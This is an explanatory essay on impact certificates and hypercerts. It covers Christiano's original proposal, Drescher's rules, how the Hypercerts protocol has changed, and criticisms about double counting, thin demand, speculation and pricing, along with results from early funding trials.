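# Criticisms of Impact Certificates and Hypercerts, and the Replies

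## How are impact certificates and hypercerts meant to work?

An impact certificate is a claim on the good done by one defined piece of work, such as a vaccine trial or a research paper. The issuer, the person or group that does the work, creates the certificate. Its owner can divide or sell it, and a buyer can resell it. Investors may buy shares before anyone knows whether the work will succeed, hoping to sell them later at a higher price to a retroactive funder, a donor who pays for work after seeing its results. An impact market brings these parties together. A hypercert is an impact certificate in a standard digital format that records who did what and when, what impact they claim, and what rights the holder has.

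Most philanthropy pays in advance, so grantmakers have to judge from a proposal whether a team will deliver. Advocates of certificates want investors to make that judgement with their own money, which would leave donors the easier task of judging what has already worked. Scott Alexander compares this to venture capital for charity in *Impact Markets*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

### The proponents

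Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed certificates of impact in 2014. The following year, he and Katja Grace, also an AI researcher, announced ten rounds of $1,000 each to buy certificates from people who had already done something useful.

Dawn Drescher, whose earlier posts appeared under the name Denis Drescher, leads a team called Impact Markets, which developed a fuller design from 2022. She is particularly concerned about what she calls the distribution mismatch, in which an investor can lose only the sum invested, while the harm a project does has no such limit. Her remedy is the Impact Attribution Norm, first called Attributed Impact, under which a certificate is worth no more than the lower of the value one could have expected from the project before it began (ex ante) and the value the project turned out to have (ex post).

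The Hypercerts Foundation grew out of Protocol Labs, a company that develops decentralised internet technology. David Dalrymple presented the research at a conference in March 2022, and a small team began building the software late that year. The foundation then took over the work as an independent body, with some funding from Protocol Labs.

Manifund, a philanthropic startup with a funding website, built a system in 2023 to run certificates from project proposal to final payout. It has since become less enthusiastic about them.

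### Christiano's proposal

In Christiano's example, investors pay for research to develop a malaria vaccine. If the research succeeds, the developers declare themselves owners of a certificate for the project and give shares in it to the investors, much as a company distributes profits. The investors then look for a philanthropist who cares about malaria prevention and honours certificates. That philanthropist considers how far the project caused the vaccine to exist, and offers what they would have paid to develop it themselves if they had known what they know now.

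A certificate is valid if whoever performed the work issued it and it is the only certificate for that work. Confirming either condition probably requires trusting the issuer, as grantmakers already do. Christiano thought ownership could be recorded by word of mouth, on a bulletin board, by a trusted central party or on the Bitcoin blockchain.

The pricing rule arises because people who accept the system treat owning the certificate for a deed as equivalent to having done the deed. A donor should therefore be indifferent between spending $100 on a good deed and paying someone else $100 for doing it, as long as the donor ends up with the whole certificate either way. The writer Ben Kuhn took this literally. After selling Christiano and Grace half the impact of a literature review on donation matching, Kuhn told readers to regard the review as half as good a deed as before. Whether anyone can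 transfer moral credit this way is disputed, but the pricing rule only requires donors to act as if they can.

Each donor judges what the work was worth by their own values and view of the facts, since there is no official valuation. Two donors may reasonably offer very different sums.

Impact certificates include familiar kinds of giving as special cases. Making a grant is buying a certificate before the work starts, and awarding a prize is buying one afterwards. A funder can also do both, buying part of the certificate early at a discount to get a project going and more of it once the results are in. If no one trades certificates, everyone does whatever good they think best, as they do now.

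### A worked example

Suppose a project costs $10,000, has a one-in-five chance of success, and is worth nothing if it fails. Investors buy the whole certificate for $10,000. Four times in five they lose all of it, so to break even on average they must be paid $50,000 when the project succeeds (0.2 × $50,000 = $10,000).

If the retroactive funder follows Christiano's rule and pays what a success is worth to them, investors will back the project only when they expect that worth to exceed $50,000. A donor considering funding the same project directly would apply the same test, since a one-in-five chance of something worth less than $50,000 does not justify spending $10,000. So investors who care only about money should pick the projects that a well-informed donor would have picked. This holds only if no one loses anything beyond the original stake when a project fails, an assumption that Drescher's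 distribution mismatch calls into question.

Paying $50,000 for a success saves the funder no money, because backing five such projects directly would cost the same and also yield one success on average. But the funder doesn't have to pick teams in advance and pays only for a success. Drescher's team gives the example of a conference funder who takes a day to vet each proposal and is right one time in five. That funder needs five days of vetting for every good conference. A retroactive funder skips those five days and also keeps the money invested in the meantime.

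Impact certificates save money only if investors choose projects better than the funder would. Alexander gives an example in which a quarter of malaria charities succeed, each charity costs $1 million, and a skilled investor can find ones that succeed half the time. The funder would spend $4 million per success and the investor spends $2 million, so any price in between leaves both better off. In the $10,000 example, an investor who can find projects with a two-in-five chance of success breaks even at $25,000, so the two can bargain over a price between $25,000 and $50,000.

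An investor who spreads money over five independent projects, each with a 20% chance of success, still has about a 33% chance that none succeeds (0.8^5). Even a successful project may not find a buyer. If investors think there is a 50% chance that somebody will pay for a success, the break-even price doubles from $50,000 to $100,000. The wait also raises the price, since an investor who could have earned 10% elsewhere over a year needs $55,000 instead of $50,000 to break even.

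The price also doubles if the issuer keeps half the certificate while investors still put up the full $10,000, because the investors then collect only half of what the funder pays. Alexander is openly torn about this, because letting founders keep a share gives talented people a reason to start charities but also diverts money from beneficiaries.

Christiano argued more generally that if everyone who valued some kind of impact used certificates, the price of a unit of it would equal the marginal cost of producing it. Anyone who could produce it for less would produce more and sell the certificates, and anyone whose costs were higher would do better to buy them. Cheap projects would then earn more than they cost. Christiano saw this transfer from donors to people with cheap opportunities as a theoretical problem that would be worst for the system's early adopters. But he guessed that many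 such opportunities currently go unused, and that using them matters more than who keeps the surplus.

### Selling the shares

Few investors can pay for a whole project, and most projects are useless if only half-funded. Alexander prefers to solve this by dividing the certificate into many shares and using an assurance contract, in which each investor promises to buy shares only if the total pledged covers what the project needs. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works on the same principle.

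Manifund sells shares in a project by auction. Its *Impact certificates* gives the example of a research team seeking at least $5,000 for a model to forecast pandemics. Each investor offers a sum of money and names a valuation for the whole project. The site accepts bids from the highest valuation downwards until it has sold every share, and all successful bidders buy at the lowest valuation accepted. If investors bid $1,000 at a $10,000 valuation, $3,000 at $8,000, $2,000 at $6,000 and $3,000 at $5,000, the first three bids succeed and the project sells for $6,000. If the bids total less than the minimum, nobody pays and the project does not go ahead.

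Accredited investors can trade the shares while the work continues. In Manifund's example, an investor pays $3,000 for half of a project. A foundation later values the finished work at $18,000, and the investor sells that half for $9,000. For legal reasons, the investor can use the $6,000 profit only for donations to charity, so the market is for people who want to give more money away.

### What a hypercert records

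Christiano left the form of the certificate almost entirely open, and hypercerts are an attempt to specify it. Dalrymple, who publishes as davidad, wrote the first technical draft, *Hypercerts* (2022). It likens hypercerts to stock certificates and treats all possible good works as points in an abstract space. Each hypercert covers a region of that space. At every point in the space, the ownership shares must add up to either zero, meaning no one has claimed that work, or one, meaning identifiable owners hold all of it. Contributors must sign before a new claim can be created, and owners must sign before their share can be reduced.

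The Hypercerts Foundation (2023), in a draft white paper, turned this into a record with six fields. Its example is protecting trees.

| Field | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Everyone who claims to do or have done the work | Contributor 1 |
| Scope of work | The activity | Protecting trees in area X |
| Time of work | Start and end dates | The year 2013 |
| Scope of impact | Which effects the certificate covers | Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere |
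| Time of impact | The period over which those effects count | From 2013, indefinitely |
| Rights of the owners | What a holder may do or receive | Public display of support |

A hypercert records the work done, but not the size of its impact. For example, it might record that someone protected 200 trees in 2022. The issuer can publish a separate evaluation estimating that this removed five tons of carbon dioxide, and an auditor who finds some of the trees unhealthy can publish an estimate of four tons.

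Owners can divide a hypercert by fraction or by content. Dividing by fraction is simpler. The contributors might give a funder 10% and keep 90% for later buyers. Dividing by content could turn the tree project into one hypercert for carbon dioxide and another for every other benefit, including biodiversity, so that donors with different interests each pay for their own part. Under the white paper's rules, an issuer cannot exclude negative effects. Owners can also merge hypercerts, for example by combining those for several quarters' work on a piece of software into one for the finished release. If someone who owns half a hypercert splits it by date, they get half of each new one, and the other owner's half stays as it was.

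An owner who wants to be the final buyer can retire a hypercert by sending it to an address from which no one can move it. The white paper also forbids hypercerts to overlap, since overlap would permit double counting, where people sell or claim credit for the same impact more than once. But users can enter whatever they like on several blockchains, so the foundation planned search tools to help evaluators find conflicts.

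### What the protocol leaves to others

Hypercerts deliberately don't specify how to evaluate impact, and this is their largest omission. When Protocol Labs introduced the idea, it said that hypercerts don't solve the problem of measuring impact, because the right method differs from field to field. It expected specialist evaluators to build reputations as credit-rating agencies do. It argued that a retroactive funder wants frank assessments because it has yet to decide what to fund, whereas a grantmaker that has already paid and the charity that took the money would both prefer good news.

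The protocol does not set prices or choose a funding method either. Donors may use grants, prizes, auctions or votes, and they must promise to pay later, because the incentive depends on that promise. Protocol Labs gives the example of a funder who commits to spending $5 million on biodiversity hypercerts every six months for ten years. The white paper advises against retroactive funding where time will not resolve any uncertainty, since an ordinary grant is simpler when everyone already knows what the work will achieve.

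### Changes to the technology and to transfers

The foundation's rules on resale have changed several times. At its launch, it said each hypercert token could move only once, from a project to its supporters. Under that rule, the investors in Christiano's vaccine could not have sold to the philanthropist. The white paper made hypercerts transferable by default and let the creator restrict transfers. Version 1.0 of the software offered three settings: free transfer, no transfer, or transfer by the original creator only (Hypercerts Foundation, *Minting*). A hypercert marketplace followed in 2024, according to the foundation's *Announcements* (2025).

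During 2025 the Hypercerts Foundation moved the records themselves off the blockchain and onto AT Protocol, the open network behind the social media service Bluesky. The foundation's *What are Hypercerts?* now states that a hypercert is a data record and "not a token". The core record covers who did what, when and where. Location is new to the core record, which no longer includes the scope and time of impact. Other people attach measurements and evaluations from their own accounts, and the issuer cannot control who does so.

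The permanence of hypercert records has become less certain. The white paper promised that no one could withdraw a claim. The Hypercerts Foundation's *Core Data Model* describes records as immutable once created, but according to the foundation's *FAQ*, users can delete them, though copies may persist for a time. The foundation's *Roadmap* lists permanent backups as planned.

Funders currently get a receipt. The Hypercerts Foundation's *Funding & Value Flow* describes it as a record, usually made by the payment processor or grant platform, of who funded which work, how much they paid and when. Creating the record is voluntary, and the funder can stay anonymous. The foundation plans to bring back tokens as an optional wrapper, with at most one per claim and transfer rules that range from no resale to free trade. A separate rights record can already state whether a holder may sell and on what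 terms. But the foundation has not yet built the token layer or the planned feature that would freeze a claim before anyone pays for it, so investors who want a resellable share must for now arrange it outside the new protocol.

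## What does the buyer own, and can the same impact be counted twice?

One objection to impact certificates is that a past deed can't be transferred. Someone who buys the certificate for last year's bednet distribution doesn't become the person who paid for the nets. If owning impact means anything, it has to mean something other than having done the deed.

### Selling a good deed

A commenter on Christiano's 2014 post *Certificates of impact* raised an awkward case in which two donors each give $100, one to charity X and the other to charity Y. Five years later, both have changed their minds about which charity was better, so they swap certificates. Each now owns the impact of the other's donation.

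Another reader imagined buying certificates as a young idealist and selling them as an old cynic. The philanthropist who bought them would believe they were funding the original project, when they were "just putting money into my pocket". The reader suggested entrusting the certificates to an organisation such as the charity evaluator GiveWell, or making each certificate harder to trade after its first month. Someone else pointed out that heirs who don't care about the work might sell the certificates they inherit.

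A more basic question was why anyone should want a certificate that brings no social status. Christiano had conceded that owning one would probably carry less prestige than doing the work. He replied that readers could treat ownership as a way of accounting for how far each person was responsible for causing an outcome. He argued only that the convention would have good results if people adopted it, and left readers to find their own reasons for following it.

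The convention works only if sellers lose something by giving up a certificate. In *Losing a certificate*, Christiano and Grace (2015) argued that sellers should treat the loss as if it undid the good their project did. They applied this rule to their own purchases that year, telling applicants in *$10k of Experimental EA Funding* to accept an offer only if they would be willing to undo their project's humanitarian impact for that sum. The rule matters because the price should match both the cost of producing a little more of the impact and what a donor will pay for it, and sellers who thought they were giving up nothing would accept any price. Christiano and Grace recognised that someone who cares only about consequences should in a sense always take the money, since the sale doesn't actually undo the project's good. But under the convention, a seller who accepts too little has made a loss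 and may do better to return the money.

By this accounting, the two regretful donors have each undone one donation and made the other. There is still one donation to X and one to Y, and neither is counted twice. Likewise, the old cynic has given up the good deed, and the philanthropist has taken it over by reimbursing the cynic. However, the philanthropist has refunded an old gift with money that could have paid for new work. Ordinary donations avoid this problem because they are irrevocable. Christiano regarded the option to resell as an advantage because it makes buying a certificate less of a commitment. It is an open question whether the extra giving this encourages outweighs the money spent on refunds.

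### When only some people follow the convention

The commenter who devised the regret swap also described a trade between a believer and a sceptic. A foundation thinks each dollar it spends on certificates does as much good as $2 donated to charity X. A donor with a charity budget of $100 thinks the foundation is wasting half its money. The donor borrows $50 from savings, gives $150 to X, sells the whole certificate to the foundation for $50 and puts that money back into savings.

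The foundation believes its $50 secured a $150 donation, when its other options offered only the equivalent of $100. The donor believes they redirected $50 to a better cause. But the donor would have given $100 anyway, so the foundation's money added only $50. If the foundation counts all $150 and the donor still counts their own $100, together they claim $250 of giving when the charity received $150.

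Christiano argued in another exchange that outsiders cannot harm the system, because people who buy certificates without valuing them only raise the price, which benefits those who do value them. That may be true of buyers, but in this example the sceptic is the seller, and the foundation loses by taking the certificate at face value. The foundation could protect itself by asking what the donor would have done without the sale, but it would then be doing the causal analysis that the certificate was supposed to make unnecessary.

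Another commenter gave an example more favourable to certificates. Someone could do five units of good as a charity worker, or three by working in search engine optimisation and donating the earnings. Many other people want the charity job, so a believer in certificates should take the office job and offer an indifferent charity worker $5 for the certificate. This sensibly avoids crowding anyone out, but it credits the buyer with five units of good for $5.

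Taking the transfer of a deed literally therefore works only between people who both follow the convention. Kuhn, who sold half a literature review to Christiano and Grace, took a more modest view of the sale. He thought other people might still give the author nearly all the credit, and that this didn't matter much. In his view, the buyers mainly got a way to encourage more work of the kind they wanted, and their claim on the review was meant to stop him from selling more than 100% of it. Drescher similarly treats a certificate as a contract that settles who gets what share of any later reward, with no deeper meaning than other contracts have. Protocol Labs listed prestige, earlier promises and an understanding of how the whole system works as reasons for a funder to pay afterwards.

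On this account, nobody has to believe that past deeds can be transferred. But the buyer owns a share of a fixed total, and that share is worth little if the issuer can sell the same total again.

### Overlapping certificates

Double counting occurs when two certificates cover the same impact, when a seller keeps claiming the credit, or when a grant and a later sale both pay for the same work.

Certificates can overlap even if every issuer is honest. A reader of the 2015 announcement gave the example of Harvard College Effective Altruism, a student group that several people had each probably saved from collapse at different times. The group would have folded without any one of them, so each could value their own contribution at everything the group went on to achieve. If two of them sold certificates at that valuation, the buyers would pay twice for the same achievements. Christiano and Grace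 replied that they didn't expect to fund projects so dependent on particular collaborators. They said that, in general, one can count contributions in order and discount the early ones for the chance that the project would have failed. Suppose a group was certain to fold, a first rescue raised its chance of survival to 50%, and a second made survival certain. Each rescuer would get half the credit.

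In their second round of purchases, the buyers let people sell parts of a joint project but priced the parts cautiously. If a whole cake was worth $10 to them, they might pay $2 to whoever supplied the ingredients and $3 to the baker, because they couldn't tell how to divide the credit. This protects the buyers from paying twice, but in this example the contributors together get only $5 for a $10 cake unless they agree to sell as a group.

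Another reader noticed that people already double count in their heads. They reason that a project would not have happened without their own money or ideas, and forget everything else it needed. Christiano and Grace (2015), in *Implicit causal accounting vs. Explicit causal accounting*, expected certificates to improve incentives by making people agree on how to split the credit, but warned that people might do less good once they saw how small their own share was.

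### Credit the seller keeps

According to *Certificates of Impact*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, the buyer of a certificate can claim credit for the project, and the organisation that did the work must acknowledge this. If a charity sells 60% of a net distribution to a foundation but still reports the whole distribution to its other donors as its own achievement, the two organisations' claims add up to 160%.

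Some of this is harmless, because the distribution is still good evidence that the charity is competent, whoever holds the certificate, and future donors should know about it. Double counting occurs when the charity asks someone else to pay for the same impact, or when a researcher adds the charity's figures to the foundation's. People can check for this using a public record of ownership, though the record can't stop anyone from claiming credit.

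### Work paid for twice

A commenter on *Certificates of impact* described a donor who pays for bednets, receives a certificate and trades it for a pair of shoes. The same money seems to have bought both the bednets and the shoes. Christiano replied that the final holder of the certificate funds the charity. That buyer would otherwise have bought a certificate elsewhere, perhaps from the charity itself, so the donor has no net effect on the charity's funding. The donor has only bought shoes, and pretending otherwise would be like giving money to a friend and calling it charity.

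The same commenter asked whether a charity worker who receives both a salary and certificates is paid double. Christiano compared this to a company that pays its staff partly in shares. The certificates are part of the pay, and they give the worker some of the risk and a reason to perform well.

These replies assume that whoever paid first received the certificate, but a conventional grantmaker takes no certificate. Suppose a grantmaker covers the full $10,000 cost of a project, and the team later sells the whole certificate to a retroactive funder for another $10,000. The sale meets both of Christiano's conditions for validity, because the team did the work and issued only one certificate, yet two funders each believe they paid for the project. If the grantmaker had taken the certificate in exchange for the grant, the team would have had nothing left to sell.

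Christiano and Grace therefore told second-round applicants that they probably wouldn't buy work someone had already been paid to do. They also thought that neither an employer nor an employee could sell a certificate unless the two had agreed beforehand who owned it, since many people take charity jobs partly for the good they will do. Charities and their donors face the same problem. A prospective buyer suggested that a charity might treat selling certificates as ordinary fundraising, much as a company raises cash by issuing new shares that dilute its existing shareholders. Donors might accept this if they knew about it, but most have never agreed to be treated as shareholders.

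Tax deductions create another version of the problem, which Christiano set aside. A donor who deducts a gift and then recovers the money by selling the certificate gets a tax break despite having given nothing on net. Drescher suggested that funders could buy certificates through an intermediary that issues a donation receipt only when the funder permanently retires the certificate.

### Drescher's rules for issuers

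Drescher, working with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, proposed two main rules to prevent overlap. A certificate should describe the work as clearly and concretely as possible, and only the people who together hold recognised legal rights in the work should issue it. The issuers should have written contracts with anyone else who might make a claim. The contracts can fix each person's share or give a formula for calculating it later.

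Drescher compares this to a winery. Many people help make the wine possible, including employees, weather forecasters and the owner's ancestors, but by contract or custom they give up any claim to it, so the winery can bottle and sell it. Selling impact works best where contract or custom is equally clear about who has a claim.

A research paper is an easy case because authorship is well defined and anyone can check whether the paper came out. In Drescher's example, a named author promises to publish a paper proving a specified result within a specified year, sells half of the impact and leaves the other half to a named co-author. The certificate includes a statement that nobody outside the market has funded the work, which deals with the grant problem if it is true.

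Leafleting is a harder case, even with an equally precise description. Drescher imagines an activist called Eve who will hand out 1,000 copies of a particular vegan leaflet at Barbican Station in London between April 1 and August 1, 2022. The organisation behind the leaflet has waived its claims to the impact. Eve sells 90% of the impact and reserves 10% for readers who change their diet and want a share of the credit. But some of those readers may take up leafleting and sell certificates for that. Eve's impact includes theirs, and 10% of Eve's certificate is unlikely to satisfy them all. No law or custom settles who owns the impact when one person changes another's mind, so investors should pay less for the certificate.

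Eve's example also shows that issuing only one certificate per activity isn't enough to prevent double counting. Eve and a recruit hand out different leaflets on different days, so each can honestly issue the only certificate for their own work, but both certificates may count the same animals spared.

Other issuers may cheat. Drescher describes someone who sells the impact of "A fundraiser for Rethink Priorities", a research organisation, and later sells the impact of "A fundraiser at a vertical farming expo", when both are the same event. Drescher expected firms to emerge that would compile a register of every certificate issued on any market, and expected independent auditors to emerge who could vouch for issuers. Holders could also retire certificates to prove that they would never resell them, although Drescher wasn't convinced that this was necessary at first.

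Drescher admits that written contracts don't cover everyone who contributes. Papers also benefit from reviewers, casual conversations and the people who maintain shared infrastructure. If a sale rewards only the authors, the others may concentrate on their own papers and keep their ideas to themselves until they publish. Organisations that depend on selling certificates could withhold help from each other for the same reason.

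Drescher proposes dividing the proceeds so that no collaborator would gain by leaving the group. This is feasible for co-authors, but most informal contributors are too numerous, busy or distant to negotiate with, and some are dead. Rewarding them would take what Drescher calls acausal trade, in which people who never communicate act on the bargain they predict the others would accept. Drescher concedes that the rule requiring clear descriptions and contracts falls short here, but hopes that better-funded people will be less inclined to hoard ideas. That is a guess, and academic credit already gives researchers some reason to be secretive, even without payment.

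### How hypercerts handle overlap and rights

The Hypercerts Foundation tried to make each claim precise enough to compare with others. Its white paper describes work and impact with tags that issuers can combine or exclude. For example, a hypercert for work on the file-sharing system IPFS can leave out go-ipfs, one version of the software. According to Hypercerts' *FAQs*, written for the early blockchain version, the tags "planting trees" and "Germany" together cover only tree planting in Germany.

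Claims are harder to compare when people describe the same thing differently. Hypercerts' *A Consistent Impact Space* gives the example of one hypercert on the Ethereum blockchain for "IPFS" and another on the Filecoin blockchain for the web address of go-ipfs, both with the same contributor and dates. The foundation intended its search tools to find such pairs, and evaluators would then publish their views on which claim deserved support. It also hoped that each field would develop a shared vocabulary, which large funders could enforce by refusing to pay for claims that didn't use it.

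This approach handles duplicate descriptions better than shared causes. Two hypercerts overlap only if they coincide on every field, including the contributors. Eve and the recruit would list different contributors, as would two people who each claimed to have saved the Harvard group. In both cases, the hypercerts would not formally overlap, even if they counted the same good. An evaluator might notice the double counting, but would have to judge unaided who caused the good.

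The rights field was meant to specify what a buyer gets. According to the Hypercerts Foundation, this might include future retroactive rewards, income from intellectual property or just the right to display one's support publicly. Every hypercert includes the right of public display, because the record is public. In the early version this was the only right available and holders couldn't resell, so a buyer owned something close to a public acknowledgement. Holders could retire a hypercert, but only by interacting directly with the underlying contract, because the website had no button to do so.

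Some early hypercerts did give previous donors a share. Projects funded through Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for public goods, could use a list that set aside half the hypercert for the creator and gave donors one unit for roughly every dollar they had given. Someone who gave $5.60 got five units, and someone who gave 52 cents got none. This records earlier funding, so a later buyer can at least see that others have already paid.

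### What the software can enforce

The blockchain software could keep each hypercert's shares adding up to 100%, apply the creator's limits on transfers and prevent anyone from moving a retired token, but it couldn't verify that the work had happened. Issuers could list contributors by plain names or pseudonyms, so being listed didn't prove that a person had agreed to it. The record of rights had only as much legal force as the agreement behind it.

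Moving the records to AT Protocol leaves the same gap. The Hypercerts Foundation plans to allow only one token per claim, which would stop an issuer from selling two tokens for one record, but the dishonest fundraiser could still write two records for the same work and create a token for each. Hypercerts' *Funding & Tokenization* says a token could also represent a claim that the issuer can still edit, and calls for a clear warning to funders in such cases. The planned freeze would prevent changes to a claim's wording, but the claim could still be false.

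Evaluators therefore have to do much of the checking for overlap. The foundation expected hypercerts with several credible evaluations to become more relevant than those without. A participant in *Workflow and incentives behind evaluating reports + negative impact*, a discussion on the project's GitHub page, called this "wishful thinking" and pointed out that even Verra, which runs a large carbon-credit programme, has few evaluators available. The shortage is likely to affect small projects most, because checking a $500 certificate for overlap can easily cost more than the certificate is worth.

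## Will anyone buy, and will the price mean anything?

A share in a company has value because the company may one day pay out profits, but a certificate normally pays its holder nothing until someone buys it or funds a reward. One of the first commenters on *Certificates of impact*, apparently Owen Cotton-Barratt, saw this as the main obstacle to a market in good deeds. The commenter had previously considered having outside assessors value a few randomly chosen certificates, but this raised other difficulties. Demand for old certificates seemed especially doubtful, since few people might want to own a good deed from 80 years ago.

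### Committed funders and missing buyers

Christiano replied that funders give certificates value by setting out to buy them. The US National Science Foundation, for example, could buy certificates for finished research instead of funding promising proposals. Investors would then pay for certificates because they expected the foundation to want them. A funder who preferred a fixed measure of value could occasionally buy certificates at the price that measure gave, which would serve the same purpose as random assessment.

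Christiano wasn't worried that trading might later stop. If a funder buys certificates for lives saved in 2000 and nobody trades them after 2005, the funder is no worse off than someone who made a grant in 2000, since a grant can't be resold either. The commenter remained sceptical, unable to picture a present-day world full of certificates from 1800.

This answer works for the last funder, who wanted the good deed, but it doesn't help an investor who meant to resell the certificate and ended up making a donation instead. In a LessWrong discussion of the proposal, one reader objected that Christiano's theory of prices treats certificates like ordinary products, which people use up. Because certificates accumulate, the reader thought they were more like money. People accept money because they expect others to accept it later, and investors without a committed funder would be relying on the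 same expectation.

Even moderate doubt about whether anyone will buy can stop a good project. In the $10,000 example, with a one-in-five chance of success, investors who see a 50% chance of finding a buyer need a successful project to sell for $100,000 to break even. Suppose a funder would pay $60,000. The project is worth backing because its expected value is $12,000, but the investors expect to receive only $6,000, so they don't fund it. If there were three such funders, each with an independent 50% chance of buying, the chance of at least one sale would be 87.5%. The break-even price would fall to about $57,000, and the project could go ahead.

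A reader of Astral Codex Ten gave another reason to want several buyers. Investors who have to guess one funder's tastes will want compensation for the risk of guessing wrong, so the funder pays for information it already had. With many buyers, differences in taste tend to average out.

Drescher expected liquidity, the ease of finding someone to trade with, to be "a huge bottleneck" at first. In the discussion of *impact certificates on a blockchain*, Drescher therefore preferred shares in a type of intervention, pooled from several charities, to a separate market for each project. Ryan Carey, a researcher in the same discussion, thought an inactive resale market would not be a disaster because donors could still judge work after it was done. That may be enough for donors, but investors would still need buyers for their certificates.

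### Speculation and a price that only rises

Interest in certificates revived in 2021, when digital collectibles were selling for large sums. That May, Noora Health, which runs education programmes for mothers of newborns in South Asia, auctioned a token. The investor Paul Graham, a long-time supporter of Noora, won it with a bid then worth $5.23 million. He was paying for future work, so the sale was closer to a donation than to a retroactive purchase.

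The essayist Gwern Branwen, commenting on Christiano's post that year, feared that the market for certificates would become like the one for digital art. Buyers would try to guess what other buyers would want, and the supposed talent scouts would really be marketers trying to resell their certificates.

Branwen proposed certificates whose price could only rise. Anyone could take a certificate from its owner by paying more than the last price. The owner would get back what they had paid, and the creator would receive the difference. In Branwen's example, Christiano sells the certificate for a blog post for 1 ether, a digital currency. A second buyer pays 1.1 ether, of which 1 goes to the first buyer and 0.1 to Christiano. A third pays 10, of which 1.1 goes to the second buyer and 8.9 to Christiano. Christiano has received 10 ether in all, and the first two buyers have broken even.

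Carey objected that resale profits give people a reason to research projects and back good ones early. People who chose well would also have more money for the next project. Under Branwen's rule, the price also couldn't fall in response to bad news. If a project is equally likely to prove worth $0 or $2, its certificate should trade at $1, but it would stay at $1 even after everyone learned that the project was worthless. Cautious buyers might therefore never bid that high, and the price would reflect only the lowest value the project could have.

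Branwen replied that the market for new certificates would reflect bad news about a kind of work, because people would stop buying certificates for it. Old prices are a poor guide to the value of new work, since a certificate for treating iodine deficiency 20 years ago may deserve a high price even if further treatment today would achieve almost nothing. Carey agreed that looking at new certificates partly solved the problem for activities people repeat. They still disagreed about the purpose of certificates. Branwen wanted them to pay for past performance and left forecasting to prediction markets, whereas Carey wanted them to attract people who would do useful work for profit.

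In the $10,000 example, an investor who funds the project under Branwen's rule gets back $10,000 at best. If buyers appear only for successes, the investor recovers that money one time in five and loses $8,000 on average. Only a donor would accept those terms, so the rule prevents speculative profits but also keeps out the commercial money that certificates were meant to attract. Carey suggested a compromise in which resellers would give the creator a fixed percentage of their profits. Drescher considered similar schemes but noted that the more the creator receives, the less is left for the investors who do the checking.

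Branwen's fear is most justified when no funder has committed to buy. If a funder has committed, people can still overpay, but someone will eventually judge what the work itself is worth.

### What should a funder pay for?

Funders may pay for work that would have happened anyway. Christiano gave the example of high-energy physicists who would have to go out of their way to avoid doing some cosmology. They could sell certificates for that cosmology even though the funders' money had no effect on their research.

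Christiano replied that the payments might still lead to other work. Without them, the physicists might not bother to publish their results in a form cosmologists could use, because their own colleagues wouldn't respect them for it. This relies on his guess that many cheap opportunities currently go unused, and nobody has measured whether they do. A funder looking at a finished paper also can't easily tell which physicist needed the money.

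Carey's *Will “impact certificates” value only impact?* predicts that buyers will pay less for work that would have been done anyway. Most people would pay more for a certificate from a broke artist who couldn't otherwise paint than from one with a $10 million trust fund. Carey concluded that buyers are acquiring the role of patron. If the patron deserves a fifth of the credit, sellers should ask a fifth of the price, which might attract more buyers. But the price would then be a worse measure of the project's value. Carey also expected buyers to pay less the further removed they were from the original patron, which would make it harder to resell at a profit.

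Another objection applies even when the work depends on the money. A reader commenting on Manifund's announcement of its 2024 market imagined that Alice needs $1 for a project worth $10 to a funder. An ordinary grantmaker would pay $1 and have $9 left for other projects. A retroactive funder who pays full value spends all $10, and the extra $9 goes to the investor, or to Alice if she kept the certificate.

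Another commenter made this point using a grantmaker's minimum standard. A funder that requires at least 10 units of good per dollar will also find some projects that offer 12 or 20. If it buys every certificate at 10 units per dollar, it gets only 10 from those better projects too. The commenter suggested paying at the funder's average rate instead, though that rate might be hard to work out.

The market was for ACX Grants 2024, a funding round run through Alexander's blog, and its design partly answered this objection. It offered only projects that Alexander had already declined to fund directly, so he had first pick of the obvious bargains. An investor who profited from the rest would probably have noticed something he had missed.

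The payment rule was also meant to preserve the surplus. Funders were to take the grant they would have made in advance and divide it by the chance of success. A funder who would have given $20,000 to a conference with a 50% chance of going well would pay $40,000 if it succeeded. On average, funders would spend the same as on ordinary grants.

For the $10,000 project, this rule gives $50,000, the price at which investors break even. Investors who share the funder's estimate of the odds therefore expect no profit, or a loss if they have any doubt about the sale. One commenter who had discussed the design with Alexander worried less about the funders than about investors taking risks without a premium.

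The rule also fails when a funder would have refused a grant. Suppose Bob's project costs $10, and the funder sees a 1% chance that it will produce $100 of value. The funder would turn Bob down, so there is no grant to divide by the odds. But an investor who sees better odds, backs the project and is proved right has shown exactly the judgement the market is supposed to reward. Rachel Weinberg of Manifund thought the funder should pay the full $100, since it would pay nothing for similar projects that failed. The objector replied that paying full value leaves no surplus.

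Investors had reason to be unsure which rule would apply. In an example Alexander gave on Astral Codex Ten, a charity pays full value for the passage of a law, $75,000, because that is the most it would have spent to get the law passed. Two investors who put in $25,000 each make a 50% profit. But Manifund told prospective funders that they could choose the method of valuation.

### The trials

| Trial | Final buyer or prize-giver | Money | Projects |
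|---|---|---|---|
| Impact Purchase, 2015 | Christiano and Grace | $10,000 planned | Ten rounds planned |
| Forecasting mini-grants, 2023 | Alexander's blog | $33,220 invested, about $31,000 in final offers | 18 |
| Open Philanthropy essay contest, 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $225,000 in prizes, none to essays with certificates | 5 essays with certificates |
| Manifold Community Fund, 2023–24 | Manifold | $16,000 paid | 12 |
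| ChinaTalk essay contest, 2023–24 | ChinaTalk and Manifold | $6,000 in prizes | 9 listed |
| ACX Grants 2024 market | Five funders | About $50,000 invested | 12 |

The Impact Purchase tested whether people would sell. Christiano and Grace supplied the money themselves, so investors didn't have to predict what a later funder would want. They announced the final round in December 2015. Carey later described impact purchases as "thin on buyers".

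The 2023 mini-grants were the first full test with investors. Alexander promised at least $20,000 for forecasting projects, and five judges valued the results about six months later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *impact market mini grants results*, the median valuations came to $21,125, and only one project made a profit. That project was a series of rationality classes at the University of Maryland, which attracted 60 students instead of the expected ten. An investor had paid $300 for the whole certificate, and the judges valued it at $7,500. The investor received the full amount because the teacher had kept no share.

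Alexander and Austin Chen of Manifund then raised their offers for two other projects they liked. This brought the total to about $31,000 and the number of profitable projects to three. The investors lost more than the totals suggest, because founders who had kept shares received some of the money.

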